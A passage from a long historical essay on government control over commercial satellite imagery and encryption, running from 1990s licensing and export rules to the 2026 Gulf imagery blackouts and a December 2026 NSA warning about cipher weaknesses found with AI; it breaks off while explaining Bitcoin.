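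Distrust of government was stronger among the people who used the pictures. American broadcasters had objected to the licensing rules since the 1980s, arguing that an order to withhold images from the press would be a prior restraint. Bernstein later made the same objection to the encryption rules. Arms-control experts wanted to check what governments said about other countries' weapons. In January 2000 the Federation of American Scientists, the group the atomic scientists had founded, published Ikonos pictures of a North Korean missile site. John Pike, who led the project, said the site was too primitive to support a serious missile programme. Other analysts replied that he had read too much into a few pictures. In December 2002 the Institute for Science and International Security used commercial images to identify nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak in Iran, which an opposition group had named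 that August.

These experts became customers of an industry they had done little to create. Two presidents of different parties decided on privatisation before any private operator existed to ask for it, and the companies that came later wanted a market and federal contracts. SPOT and the Russian sales then made it harder for Washington to refuse them. Distrust of government explains some of the demand for the images, but very little about who was allowed to sell them.

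### Limits on images of Israel

In 1996 Congress passed the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, a special rule for Israel. It allowed American companies to collect or sell satellite images of the country only if the images were no more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. Officials also applied the rule to Gaza and the West Bank. In practice the limit was 2 metres per pixel, so a car would cover only about two pixels.

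The limit stayed there long after foreign companies began selling sharper images. By 2012, Airbus was selling far sharper ones from its French-built Pléiades satellites. The law required American officials to keep the limit in line with the market, but they did so only after several years of outside pressure. Michael Fradley and Andrea Zerbini, Oxford archaeologists who used satellite images to monitor ancient sites, documented the mismatch and pressed officials to correct it. In 2020 the Commerce Department lowered the limit to 0.4 metres.

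### Buying the pictures

The government could have used shutter control when it attacked Afghanistan in October 2001. Instead, the military's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to every Ikonos image of the war zone, for about $1.9 million a month. It let the deal end after two months.

The Congressional Research Service noted that the purchase spared the government a probable court challenge, because a news organisation could have contested a shutter order under the First Amendment. Without such an order, journalists who wanted to see the results of the bombing had nothing to contest. Critics called the purchase "chequebook shutter control". Space Imaging had no commercial reason to object, because it was paid for pictures it might otherwise have struggled to sell. By early 2002 the industry had still not made a profit and relied largely on federal purchases to stay in operation.

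President George W. Bush's administration made that reliance official policy in April 2003, when it told agencies to use commercial images as far as practical and to keep their own satellites for what companies could not do. Firms then needed long government contracts to survive. Space Imaging failed to win one and sold itself to a rival, which became GeoEye. In 2010 GeoEye and DigitalGlobe, formerly WorldView, won contracts worth up to $7.3 billion over ten years. Two years later the government cut GeoEye's share to save money, and DigitalGlobe took over GeoEye. DigitalGlobe later became part of Maxar, whose imaging business changed its name to Vantor in 2025.

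A customer this large can ruin a company by spending less, and it does not have to explain that decision as a regulator would when refusing a licence or setting its conditions.

### The rules of 2020

By the late 2010s dozens of companies in many countries were selling images, and American firms complained that their own government was holding them to limits that foreign sellers ignored. In May 2020 the Commerce Department replaced its rules with a system that compares each American satellite with what is already on sale:

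| What the satellite can produce | Main consequence for the company |
|---|---|
| Images much like those that foreign companies sell | Basic conditions, and no shutter orders |
| Images that only other American licence holders sell | The government can order temporary limits |
| Images that nobody sells | Temporary limits, and extra conditions that normally last for up to three years |

These rules made the ease-of-copying explanation part of regulation. Officials gave up the power to order a blackout where a customer could get the same picture from Airbus. But they kept their contracts, and they could still ask a company to withhold images. If an American satellite is no better than its foreign competitors, officials may be able to restrict its images only by asking the company or buying them.

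### What the images exposed

Cheap, frequent satellite images let people outside government prove things they could not prove before. Journalists and researchers used them to find detention camps in China's Xinjiang region. In 2021 American arms-control researchers found more than a hundred missile silos under construction in China's western desert, using images from Planet.

After Russian troops left the Ukrainian town of Bucha in the spring of 2022, Moscow said the bodies in the streets had appeared only after its withdrawal. The New York Times compared video from the street with Maxar satellite images taken in mid-March, when Russian soldiers still held the town, and found dark shapes the size of bodies already lying in the same places.

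The same images also show where armies are. Maxar's pictures of Russian forces massing near Ukraine helped persuade the public in early 2022 that American warnings of an invasion were serious. In November 2023, several suppliers became more cautious after The New York Times used satellite images to report the positions of Israeli tanks in Gaza. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Key providers of satellite images have begun to restrict imagery of Gaza*, which drew on a report by the news site Semafor, Planet restricted or obscured some images and Maxar released its pictures after a long delay. Airbus, a European company outside American licensing, did not share images.

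### Military misuse, feared and documented

Thompson described the scenario that worried American officials in 2007. Iran, his example of a hostile state, would obtain a very sharp image of an American base in Qatar, pick out the command buildings and hit them with missiles carrying chemical weapons.

In January 2007 British forces in Basra reported finding printed Google Earth images of their bases in insurgents' homes. The gunmen who attacked Mumbai in 2008 had studied their targets on Google Earth. It is hard to say how much the images helped the attackers in either case, since the insurgents lived near the bases and the hotels among the Mumbai targets were open to the public.

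Evidence from the war in Ukraine is more worrying but less certain. In 2024 The Atlantic reported that someone had repeatedly ordered images of Ukrainian sites from American companies around the time Russian missiles hit them. Ukrainian officers suspected Russia of buying through intermediaries. Maxar denied selling to Russia. The timing alone does not identify the customers, because journalists and Ukraine's allies also wanted pictures of the same places.

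American licences do not bind Chinese companies. In 2025 the State Department accused Chang Guang, a Chinese satellite company with state owners, of supplying images that helped the Houthi movement in Yemen attack American ships. The company denied it. If the accusation is right, an armed group could get images for targeting even if American companies withheld theirs.

### Ukraine loses access

Ukraine had no imaging satellites to match Russia's when Russia invaded. It relied on pictures from American companies, many of which came through an online service that Maxar ran for the American government. The government had paid for the images and decided which allies could log in.

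In March 2025, a week after a hostile meeting between President Trump and President Zelensky at the White House, the United States suspended Ukraine's access to satellite images supplied through a government programme. Officials were pressing Ukraine to negotiate and had also paused other intelligence. Maxar said the government had made the decision about its own programme and that the company's contracts with other customers continued. The United States restored access within about a week, after Ukraine agreed to a ceasefire proposal.

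Shutter orders had never provided for this kind of control. The satellites kept taking pictures and Maxar could still sell them, but a government that was one of its customers had closed an account. Ukraine had become slightly less vulnerable to such a cutoff in 2022, when a charity used public donations to buy it the use of a radar satellite from Iceye, a Finnish company.

### The blackout of 2026

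On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which fired back at targets across the Gulf. A week later Planet began delaying the release of its images of the Gulf by four days, and within days extended the delay to 14 days and a wider area, according to Middle East Eye's *US satellite imagery restrictions leave journalists in the dark* (2026). Planet said it wanted to stop adversaries from using the images to target allied personnel and civilians.

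In April, Planet went further at the American government's request. It stopped general access to new images of the region and released selected ones case by case, which it called "managed distribution". The company would not say how large an area this covered. The BBC's *Concerns after satellite provider restricts Iran images following US pressure* reported that, based on a check of Planet's portal, the area seemed to include most of the Middle East, including Iraq, Lebanon, Israel and Gaza. The Defense Department did not answer the BBC's questions.

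Vantor also limited who could order new images or buy old ones of areas where American and allied forces were operating. It gave a similar reason but a different account of who had decided. In a statement that Space War carried in March, the company said it "independently determines" its controls and that no government had required them.

Both companies may be telling the truth, but the result is much the same. In *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026), the researcher Ollie Ballinger says American pressure carries weight because the government is the companies' biggest customer. A firm in that position can tell what would please the government without an explicit request. That makes Vantor's independence hard to verify, although it does not prove that anyone pressured the company.

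Planet lifted its restrictions in early July, as SatNews announced in *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). Кенер (2026) reports in *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* that the company reopened about 250,000 images taken since 9 March. But by November, Planet was again telling customers that it was limiting access at the government's request. The restrictions covered much of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where no American forces were officially stationed, according to *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026), Abdel-Ghani's summary of Ballinger's film.

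### Did the restrictions protect anyone?

Officials and members of Congress feared that Iran would use the images to find American troops. The fear was reasonable, since Iran was firing at American bases, much as Thompson had imagined. A delay helps hide things that move, such as aircraft and mobile air defences, but does little to hide a barracks, which will be in the same place two weeks later. It could still prevent Iran from quickly seeing whether its missiles had hit and using that information to correct its aim.

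But Iran seems to have had other sources. In May The Washington Post counted damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites. Kelevitch (2026) explains in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* that the reporters started from 128 satellite images published by Iranian state-affiliated media. They checked 109 of these against free pictures from Sentinel-2, a European civilian satellite. Sentinel-2's 10-metre resolution is too coarse to show a car, but it can show that a hangar has gone. Iran had obtained pictures of the damage despite the blackout, and the American public learned of the damage partly from Iranian media.

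The restrictions also protected the government from embarrassment. Early in the war, satellite images had revealed more damage to American bases than the administration had acknowledged. According to Storybench's *Behind the Scenes OSI*, news organisations also used the images to investigate a strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and showed that a precision weapon had hit it. Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at the investigative group Bellingcat, told Storybench that a two-week delay made it harder to establish facts while events were still unfolding. The danger to American troops is a weaker justification for extending the restrictions to Gaza, where the images had mostly documented damage to civilian areas, than for the original delay in the Gulf.

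Free European data was the obvious alternative for journalists, and the US government tried to delay that too. On 26 May American officials asked Kaja Kallas, the European Union's foreign policy chief, to delay Sentinel images of the Gulf region, according to Voice of Vienna's *EU* (2026). In July the EU's governments agreed to delay images of part of the Gulf of Oman by 24 hours and published the decision in the EU's official journal. Two weeks later the journal printed a correction declaring the decision void, and the European Commission would not say why.

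In October, *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank* (Williams, 2026), an analysis for Bellingcat, found that Sentinel images of Gaza, parts of the West Bank and the Israeli coast had been appearing about 24 hours late since March. A week later, an EU spokesperson admitted to "restrictive measures" to protect European interests but would not confirm where they applied, as Noovo Info's *L’UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026) reports. The spokesperson said such procedures stay secret unless the EU's governments decide otherwise.

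Governments in the Gulf also saw the risk of relying on American companies. The United Arab Emirates already had five radar satellites with 25-centimetre resolution, and in August Saudi Arabia signed a defence agreement with Turkey and Pakistan, which both have imaging satellites. Kelevitch doubts that this will make anyone independent. The Emirati satellites came from a partnership with Iceye, so they depend on Finnish export policy, and Pakistan launches its satellites from China. More countries can now take sharp images from space, but most still need another government's cooperation.

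### Who can appeal

Under the 1992 Act, a company that objects to a licensing decision can ask for a hearing at the Commerce Department and then go to court, though a ruling would probably come too late to matter in a war. The Act gives no such right to a newspaper, an aid agency or a family whose house is in a satellite image. It also provides no compensation for people harmed because a company sold an image or withheld one.

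When a company withholds images voluntarily, neither the company nor its customers have a government decision to appeal. Customers could still argue that the government had used a private firm to suppress speech. In 2024 the Supreme Court held, in a case about a New York insurance regulator, that officials may not coerce companies into punishing or suppressing speech for them. But a month later it dismissed a challenge to government pressure on social media platforms, because the people suing could not show that the pressure had caused the removals they complained of. Planet's customers could prove the cause more easily, since the company told them about the government's request. They would still have to show that the government had coerced Planet and not just advised it as a valued client. Vantor's customers would first have to disprove the company's statement that it had acted alone.

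The EU's July decision was public, so critics could read the reasons and try to challenge it. A delay is harder to contest when its location and legal basis are secret, and it took Bellingcat about seven months to report the one over Gaza.

Congress may make the American arrangement more formal. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate satellite companies that hold government contracts, according to Abdel-Ghani. Some experts warn that tighter limits would send customers to Chinese suppliers without making American troops safer. Written rules could extend the government's power over the companies, but unlike an informal request, they would also give journalists a decision to challenge.

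## 2001 to 2026: encryption after the export controls

The January 2000 decision to free most encryption exports was soon challenged. Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for rules that would guarantee police access to encrypted messages, but he dropped the idea within weeks. Over the next decade, the NSA looked for ways to get access without a new law.

### What Snowden revealed

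In June 2013 Edward Snowden, who worked for an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's secret documents. The first one published was a court order requiring a Verizon subsidiary to hand over records of its customers' calls every day. Three months earlier Senator Ron Wyden had asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. "No, sir," Clapper replied, then added, "not wittingly." A federal privacy board later found no instance in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a terrorist threat to the United States. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise the programme, and Congress ended it.

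Other documents showed that the NSA was spending about $250 million a year on a programme meant partly to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems". It had also worked with GCHQ to tap the private cables between Google's data centres, which carried messages unencrypted. But some files showed that NSA analysts had been unable to read certain messages protected with PGP, the program Zimmermann gave away in 1991.

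The disclosures also did some harm. Many documents described spying on foreign governments and armies, and a House committee complained in 2016 that most of what Snowden took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. But the disclosures confirmed that officials had misled the public about surveillance at home and had tried to weaken the security of products Americans used.

### The random numbers in Dual EC

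One suspected target was a standard for producing random numbers. Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so anyone who can predict a computer's random numbers can often work out its keys. In 2006 NIST approved four methods of generating random numbers. One, called Dual EC, came from the NSA and relied on two constants that nobody had explained.

A small version, using the same arithmetic as Diffie and Hellman's key exchange, shows the danger. Suppose the constants are 5 and 10, and the generator's current secret number is 7. It raises 5 to the seventh power, divides by 23 and publishes the remainder, 17, as its random number. Then it raises 10 to the seventh power, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder, 14, as its next secret.

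With large enough numbers, an outsider who sees 17 cannot work out the 14. But whoever picked the constants may know that 10 is the remainder when 5 cubed is divided by 23. That person can cube 17 to get 4,913 and divide by 23, which leaves a remainder of 14. This is the generator's secret, and with it they can calculate the next output, 13, and every one after that.

Dual EC used points on an elliptic curve in place of these small numbers, and it dropped 16 bits from each output. An attacker who knew the hidden relation would have to test up to 65,536 candidates, which a computer can do quickly. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007. They did not accuse anyone of planting the relation. NIST had published a way to choose fresh constants, but a product needed the original ones to win federal certification.

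After the Snowden documents appeared, NIST advised people to stop using Dual EC, then withdrew it in 2014. Reuters reported that RSA, one of the most vocal corporate opponents of key escrow, had made Dual EC the default in a software toolkit under a $10 million contract with the NSA. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

The case against the NSA is circumstantial, because nobody outside the agency has produced the hidden number, but it is much stronger than the case over the S-boxes in DES. Someone else also made use of the design. In 2015 Juniper, a network equipment maker, found that intruders had altered its firewall code. Researchers led by Stephen Checkoway showed that the intruders had replaced one of the Dual EC constants, which would let whoever chose the new one decrypt customers' traffic.

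### Old export ciphers and the flaws of 2015

The weak export ciphers still in many programs did damage long after the rules had gone. Besides limiting ordinary keys, the rules had held the RSA keys that protected them to 512 bits. In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK. An attacker would:

1. intercept a browser's request for a strong RSA key and change it to a request for an export key;
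2. let the server reply with a 512-bit key, which a bug made many browsers accept although they had not asked for it;
3. factor the key, which took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing;
4. read and alter whatever passed between the browser and the website.

Many servers reused the same export key until someone restarted them, so an attacker could factor it once and use the result for days. More than a third of websites with trusted security certificates would still supply such a key. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's own website.

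Logjam, published that May, did the same to the Diffie-Hellman exchange. Most of the work of breaking an exchange depends only on the prime number (23 in the earlier example), so an attacker can do it in advance. David Adrian and colleagues found that 82% of the vulnerable web servers shared one 512-bit prime. After a week of computing on that prime, they could break individual connections in about a minute. They also estimated that a national government could afford the advance computation for a 1,024-bit prime, which would have let it eavesdrop on a large share of the world's private networks.

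The officials who capped key lengths meant to expose foreigners, but two flaws disclosed in 2015, FREAK and Logjam, exposed Americans as well. Software makers deserve part of the blame, since they had fifteen years to delete the old ciphers. Nobody has traced a large theft to either flaw.

### Wiretap systems in the wrong hands

The intruders who tapped the Greek prime minister's phone in 2004 and 2005 used a wiretap system that Ericsson had built into its telephone exchanges for countries that required one. An upgrade had installed the software at Vodafone Greece, but Vodafone had not bought the controls that would have let it see which taps were running. The intruders added hidden code that switched the system on and sent copies of calls to prepaid phones. Engineers discovered the code in early 2005 only because it had interfered with text messages. Greek regulators fined Vodafone €76 million,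 but no court has convicted anyone of the tapping.

A larger breach came to light in the United States in 2024. A group of hackers known as Salt Typhoon, which American officials linked to China, had broken into the networks of at least nine telephone and internet companies. The FBI confirmed that the hackers had stolen call records, listened to some people in politics and government, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. The 1994 law had required telephone companies to build systems for this surveillance. The hackers could have learned which suspected Chinese agents the FBI was watching.

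The hackers seem to have got in through old flaws in network equipment and stolen passwords. The wiretap law did not cause the breach, and they would have got the call records without it, but because of the law the networks also held a valuable collection of data. In December 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises Americans on computer security, told people at high risk to use end-to-end encrypted messages. Only the sender and receiver can decrypt these, so a hacker inside the telephone company cannot read them. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the 1994 wiretap law obliged companies to secure their networks, but it withdrew the ruling that November.

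### What the police lost

Brittney Mills was eight months pregnant when someone shot her dead at her door in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, in April 2015. Her family said she kept a diary on her iPhone. Police had a warrant and her family's consent, but they couldn't open the phone, and Apple said it couldn't either. The diary may have held nothing useful. Because police can't tell what evidence a locked phone holds, it is hard for them to measure how much encryption hinders investigations, even when they try to do so honestly.

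The FBI overstated how often encryption kept it out of devices. In 2017 and 2018 its leaders repeatedly said the bureau had been unable to open nearly 7,800 devices in a single year. In May 2018 The Washington Post reported that the true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000, because the FBI had counted the same phones in several databases. Court statistics, by contrast, understate how often encryption hinders investigators. In 2013 state police encountered encryption in 41 wiretaps and could not read the messages in nine, but these figures leave out many relevant cases because detectives who know that a suspect uses an encrypted app may not apply for a wiretap at all.

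Police have also found ways around encryption. In 2020 French investigators broke into EncroChat, a phone service popular with drug traffickers, and by 2023 Europol credited the operation with more than 6,500 arrests. In another operation, the FBI secretly ran an encrypted phone company. Such methods work against criminal networks large enough to justify the expense, but they would be little help with a single locked phone in Baton Rouge.

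### Child abuse images

The most serious drawback of end-to-end encryption is that it makes images of child sexual abuse harder to find. When people send pictures without it, a company can calculate a fingerprint of each picture, which survives small changes such as resizing, and compare it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. American companies must report what they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes it to the police. With end-to-end encryption, the company can't make this comparison on its servers because the pictures that pass through them are encrypted.

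NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Part of the fall came from a change in counting that let companies combine reports about one widely shared image. After correcting for this, NCMEC counted 29.2 million incidents in 2024, 7 million fewer than in 2023. Most of the remaining fall was at Meta, which had begun to encrypt Facebook Messenger by default in December 2023. Child-safety groups had predicted a drop of this kind. Apple, which did little scanning, made only 267 reports in 2023.

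A fall in reports does not necessarily mean that fewer children are rescued. Facebook studied its reports from two months of 2020 and found that more than 90% concerned images it had already reported, and that copies of six videos made up more than half. German police judged nearly half of the 205,728 reports they received in 2024 to be irrelevant under criminal law. Researchers at Stanford found that American police were overwhelmed and could not easily tell which reports might lead to a child in danger.

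Britain's National Crime Agency has said that companies' reports of child abuse help the police arrest about 800 people and protect about 1,200 children a month. Reports of copied images also matter to the people in them, who know that strangers are still sharing their abuse. WhatsApp cannot read its users' messages, but it still makes more than a million reports a year from profile pictures, group names and users' complaints. These replace some of the reports lost to encryption. Relying on complaints works poorly when everyone in a conversation wants the images, because none of them will complain. In a survey Riana Pfefferkorn published in 2022, most online services found users' reports more useful than scanning for nearly every kind of abuse, with images of child abuse the main exception.

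### Apple decides

By 2016 a few companies were deciding how much encryption more than a billion people had, mostly through default settings. In 2014 Apple changed the iPhone so that the company could no longer extract most of the data from a locked phone. In April 2016 WhatsApp finished switching all its users to end-to-end encryption, though few had asked for it and none had to understand keys to use it. The encryption design came from Signal, a messaging project whose founder, Moxie Marlinspike, had much in common with the cypherpunks.

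In December 2015, a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had the husband's work iPhone but not the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. In February 2016, at the FBI's request, a magistrate ordered Apple to write software that would remove this limit and let a computer enter the guesses. Each guess took about 80 milliseconds, so the FBI could have tried all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes, or all million six-digit codes in about 22 hours.

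Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, refused. He argued that the software would work on other iPhones and that courts everywhere would ask for it. The government replied that Apple could keep the software on its own premises and use it once. Apple's argument was stronger, since prosecutors in New York and elsewhere already had other phones they wanted opened. In late March the FBI paid a contractor to break into the phone and dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on the order.

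The Justice Department's inspector general later found that parts of the FBI had not told one another what they could do. While the bureau was telling the court that only Apple could help, a contractor for one unit was close to unlocking the phone. An official in another unit seemed unhappy to lose a test case. Critics could cite the report as evidence against both the FBI's competence and its candour.

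Apple's resistance also suited its business, because it sells privacy as a feature. But Apple compromised when its business required it. Since 2018, a state-owned company has stored Chinese customers' iCloud data, with the encryption keys kept in China. The arrangement resembles the one Baker described for Turkey.

### The plan to scan phones

In August 2021 Apple proposed a way to find child sexual abuse images without viewing everyone's photographs. Before a picture was uploaded to iCloud, the phone would compare the picture's digital fingerprint with a list of known images from at least two child-protection organisations in different countries. Apple would learn nothing until an account had about 30 matches. Its staff could then see low-resolution copies of the matching pictures, and would report the user if the matches were real. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account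 at one in a trillion a year.

Within two weeks programmers had extracted the fingerprinting software from an iPhone and made harmless pictures with matching fingerprints. Apple's human reviewers would probably have caught those. It was harder to prevent a government from making the phone look for something else, because the system would compare pictures with any list it was given. Apple promised to refuse such demands, but that autumn fourteen security researchers, including Diffie, Rivest, Blaze and Schneier, replied that a promise could not bind a company under legal pressure.

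In September 2021 Apple paused its plan to scan users' photos for images of child abuse. It abandoned the plan in December 2022, the month it began to offer end-to-end encrypted iCloud backups. Two senior technical officials at GCHQ had argued that such scanning could be made safe if independent groups checked the list of images being searched for. Those checks might have limited the danger in Britain, but they would have been less reassuring in countries where the groups were not independent. In 2024 a woman who had been abused as a child sued Apple for dropping the plan while images of her circulated on its services. Apple had decided alone both to adopt the plan and to drop it, and she could challenge its decision only afterwards, in court.

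### Britain's order and other laws

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets ministers order a company to maintain the ability to remove encryption, and forbids the company to reveal the order. In February 2025 The Washington Post reported that Apple had received such an order, covering encrypted backups anywhere in the world. Two weeks later Apple stopped offering this encryption in Britain rather than build a way to bypass it. Apple could then read British users' backups, and the authorities could obtain them with an ordinary warrant.

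Apple appealed to a special tribunal, which refused in April to keep the existence of the case secret. In August the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to withdraw its demand. The Financial Times reported in October that ministers had issued a new order limited to British users. The episode showed how little accountability the Act provided. Parliament had approved the power, but voters learned of its most important use from a leak, and American diplomacy freed users elsewhere from the demand.

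In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order services to scan for child abuse images and for adults soliciting children, even in encrypted messages. Even a program that wrongly flagged only one message in 10,000 would produce 100,000 false alarms a day on a service carrying a billion messages daily. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to exclude end-to-end encrypted services. National governments argued for three years and in November 2025 settled on a text without compulsory scanning. A temporary exemption that let companies choose to scan unencrypted messages expired in April 2026, after the Parliament and governments failed to agree on an extension.

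The European Commission has separately pursued police access to data. Its June 2025 plan included work on lawful ways to get around encryption and better decryption tools for Europol by 2030. The Commission has to take account of a 2024 ruling against Russia, in which the European Court of Human Rights held that requiring Telegram to decrypt some users' messages would weaken encryption for everyone and was disproportionate.

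Since 2018, Australian officials have been able to order companies to build new capabilities, but not to introduce a "systemic weakness". The government and its critics interpret that term differently. India's 2021 rules require large messaging services to identify who first sent a message. WhatsApp told a Delhi court in 2024 that it would leave India if it had to break encryption. Canada's government proposed powers similar to Australia's in June 2025.

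### The warnings of December 2026

Government advice on ciphers became urgent in late 2026, though officials would not fully explain why. A large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could break RSA and the Diffie-Hellman exchange. In 2024 NIST published post-quantum standards to replace them, which organisations expected to spend years adopting. On 2 December 2026 the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to "immediately accelerate" the change. In a joint statement that day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office disclosed that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption already in use. The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the ciphers affected, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), an article on the news site The Record.

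Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the advice. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, a researcher in the field told Paoletto that such a warning was "quite rare". Others searched the NSA's wording for clues. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software, noticed that the agency told operators to look for elliptic curves other than the large P-384 and P-521, but did not tell them to look for RSA. Elliptic curves do the same job as older key exchanges but with shorter keys, and 256-bit curves protect much of the web. Valsorda concluded that those 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

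Ryan Hurst, another security specialist, was less sure. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), he pointed out that the agency's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. The list would have looked much the same if nobody had discovered anything, so it is weak evidence about which cipher is vulnerable.

Valsorda saw a better clue to the urgency in the NSA's new willingness to accept a hybrid because it was widely available. The agency had long advised against hybrids, which combine an old cipher with a post-quantum one so that an attacker must break both. Some cryptographers suspected its motives, and Daniel Bernstein, who had sued over Snuffle in the 1990s, was among the most outspoken. The NSA had said that hybrids added complexity, and Valsorda thought its new position made that explanation more believable.

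In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), Steven Bellovin recalls that the NSA urged a move from RSA to elliptic curves in 2005, then in 2015 told those who had not moved to save their money for post-quantum ciphers. Experts argued for years over what the agency knew. Bellovin adds that the NSA has to protect secrets for 75 years, while most people do not care if someone can read their shopping history in 2101.

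The NSA's reputation gave people reasons both to trust its warning and to doubt it. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), Schneier wrote that the agency does not issue such statements lightly, and passed on a source's claim that P-256, a 256-bit elliptic curve, was "broken". He explained that cryptographers use the word for any cipher weaker than it should be, even if nobody can yet read a message. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026), experts told Geller a day after the warning that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still move quickly.

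Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, confirmed the discovery. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, called it "new" and "valid", according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) in The Record. Whitehouse would not identify the ciphers. He had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels, so his confirmation was not fully independent. The NCSC also kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems, which suggests less alarm than the NSA's wording did. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* advised organisations to make their ciphers easy to change, but FREAK and Logjam showed that they also need to remove the old ones.

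Better evidence followed on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some encryption while testing unreleased AI models. The companies had told the government about the weaknesses and consulted it on what to disclose. NIST's post-quantum standards were not affected, and both companies would move their own systems to them by mid-2027, years earlier than planned. Two rivals reaching similar results and paying to act on them is more persuasive than an unexplained warning. But the companies will not publish their methods (Constantin, 2026), so outsiders cannot judge how bad the weaknesses are.

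Users don't need to trust the NSA much to follow its advice. If the agency wanted to keep reading messages protected by weak curves, it probably wouldn't tell people to abandon them. Academic and industry researchers designed the replacements, and NIST chose them in an open contest, whereas Dual EC had come from the NSA with unexplained constants. A hybrid of old and new ciphers gives some protection even if the new one has a flaw.

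The secrecy is harder to defend when it comes to informing the public. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), Soghoian, a privacy researcher, observed that the agency that cryptographers trust least had supplied the most useful information. NIST (2026), which sets the civilian standards, said it was confident in the post-quantum ciphers and urged a faster change, but did not say which older ciphers were affected. Soghoian understood that the experts who knew more were sworn to secrecy. He feared that panic would lead to rushed upgrades and failures.

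He also asked whether the NSA had found the weaknesses first and kept them for its own use. There is no public evidence that it did. If it had, its silence would have left everyone less time to change. Soghoian wants people outside the intelligence agencies to help decide whether to disclose such weaknesses.

The agency may now seek more control over the research itself. In *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, two unnamed sources said the agency was considering security clearances for AI-industry code-breaking research and a first look at important findings. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal rules or who would enforce them. The sources also said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused research at the agency's request. Inman's voluntary reviews of the 1980s never required anyone to stop work.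 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such discoveries and when. Schneier expects OpenAI's pause to help for only a few months, until open-source models can do the same work.

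## 2008 to 2026: cryptocurrency as control without a controller

Encryption can hide what people write to each other, but a bank still has to know who paid whom. David Chaum, the American cryptographer who designed untraceable digital cash, thought payment records were becoming as revealing as letters. In *Security Without Identification*, Chaum (1985) warned of a "dossier society" in which computers would infer people's habits, movements and friendships from their ordinary purchases. He worried about companies as well as governments.

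### A banknote the bank cannot trace

Chaum proposed a digital banknote that a bank signs without seeing it. He compared it to a slip of paper sealed in an envelope with a carbon lining. The bank takes a dollar from the customer's account and stamps the envelope, and the stamp goes through to the slip. When a shop deposits the slip, the bank recognises its own stamp but can't tell whose envelope it came from.

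The small RSA numbers from 1977 show how this works. The bank publishes 33 and the power 3, and keeps the power 7 secret.

1. Alice picks a note number, 19, and a random number to hide it, 2. She cubes the 2 to get 8, multiplies by 19 to get 152, divides by 33 and sends the bank the remainder, 20.
2. The bank takes a dollar from her account, raises 20 to its secret power, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 26.
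3. Alice divides 26 by her hiding number and gets 13, which is the bank's signature on 19.
4. A shop cubes 13 to get 2,197 and divides by 33. The remainder is 19, so the note is genuine.

The bank has seen 20 and 26, but the shop deposits 19 and 13. Other note numbers, combined with other hiding numbers, would also have produced 20, so the bank cannot link the two pairs, however much computing it does.

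Chaum's system still needed the bank to issue the notes and keep a list of those already deposited, because anyone can copy a number and try to spend it twice. He also let the payer reveal a note's number so that the bank could trace it, which he expected to discourage bribery and extortion. His company, DigiCash, went bankrupt in 1998.

The cypherpunks wanted money that governments could not tax, and some of them wanted to do without banks. In 1998 Wei Dai, a computer engineer, sent their mailing list a proposal for "b-money", whose users would keep the accounts themselves. He was fascinated by the idea of a community where government was "permanently forbidden and permanently unnecessary". *Wei Dai/Satoshi Nakamoto 2009 Bitcoin emails* shows that Nakamoto, the inventor of Bitcoin, asked Dai for citation details before publishing the design.

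### How Bitcoin does without a bookkeeper

Nobody has established who Satoshi Nakamoto was. In February 2009, a month after releasing the Bitcoin software, Nakamoto wrote in *Bitcoin open source implementation of P2P currency* that people had to trust central banks not to debase their money, but that "the history of fiat currencies is full of breaches of that trust". (Governments issue fiat currencies without backing them with gold or anything else.) Nakamoto also accused commercial banks of lending out deposits in "waves of credit bubbles" and failing to protect customers' privacy.

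Bitcoin keeps its accounts in a public record, the blockchain, which thousands of computers copy. A payment goes through in four steps:

1. Alice signs a message that transfers coins to Bob and sends it to the network.
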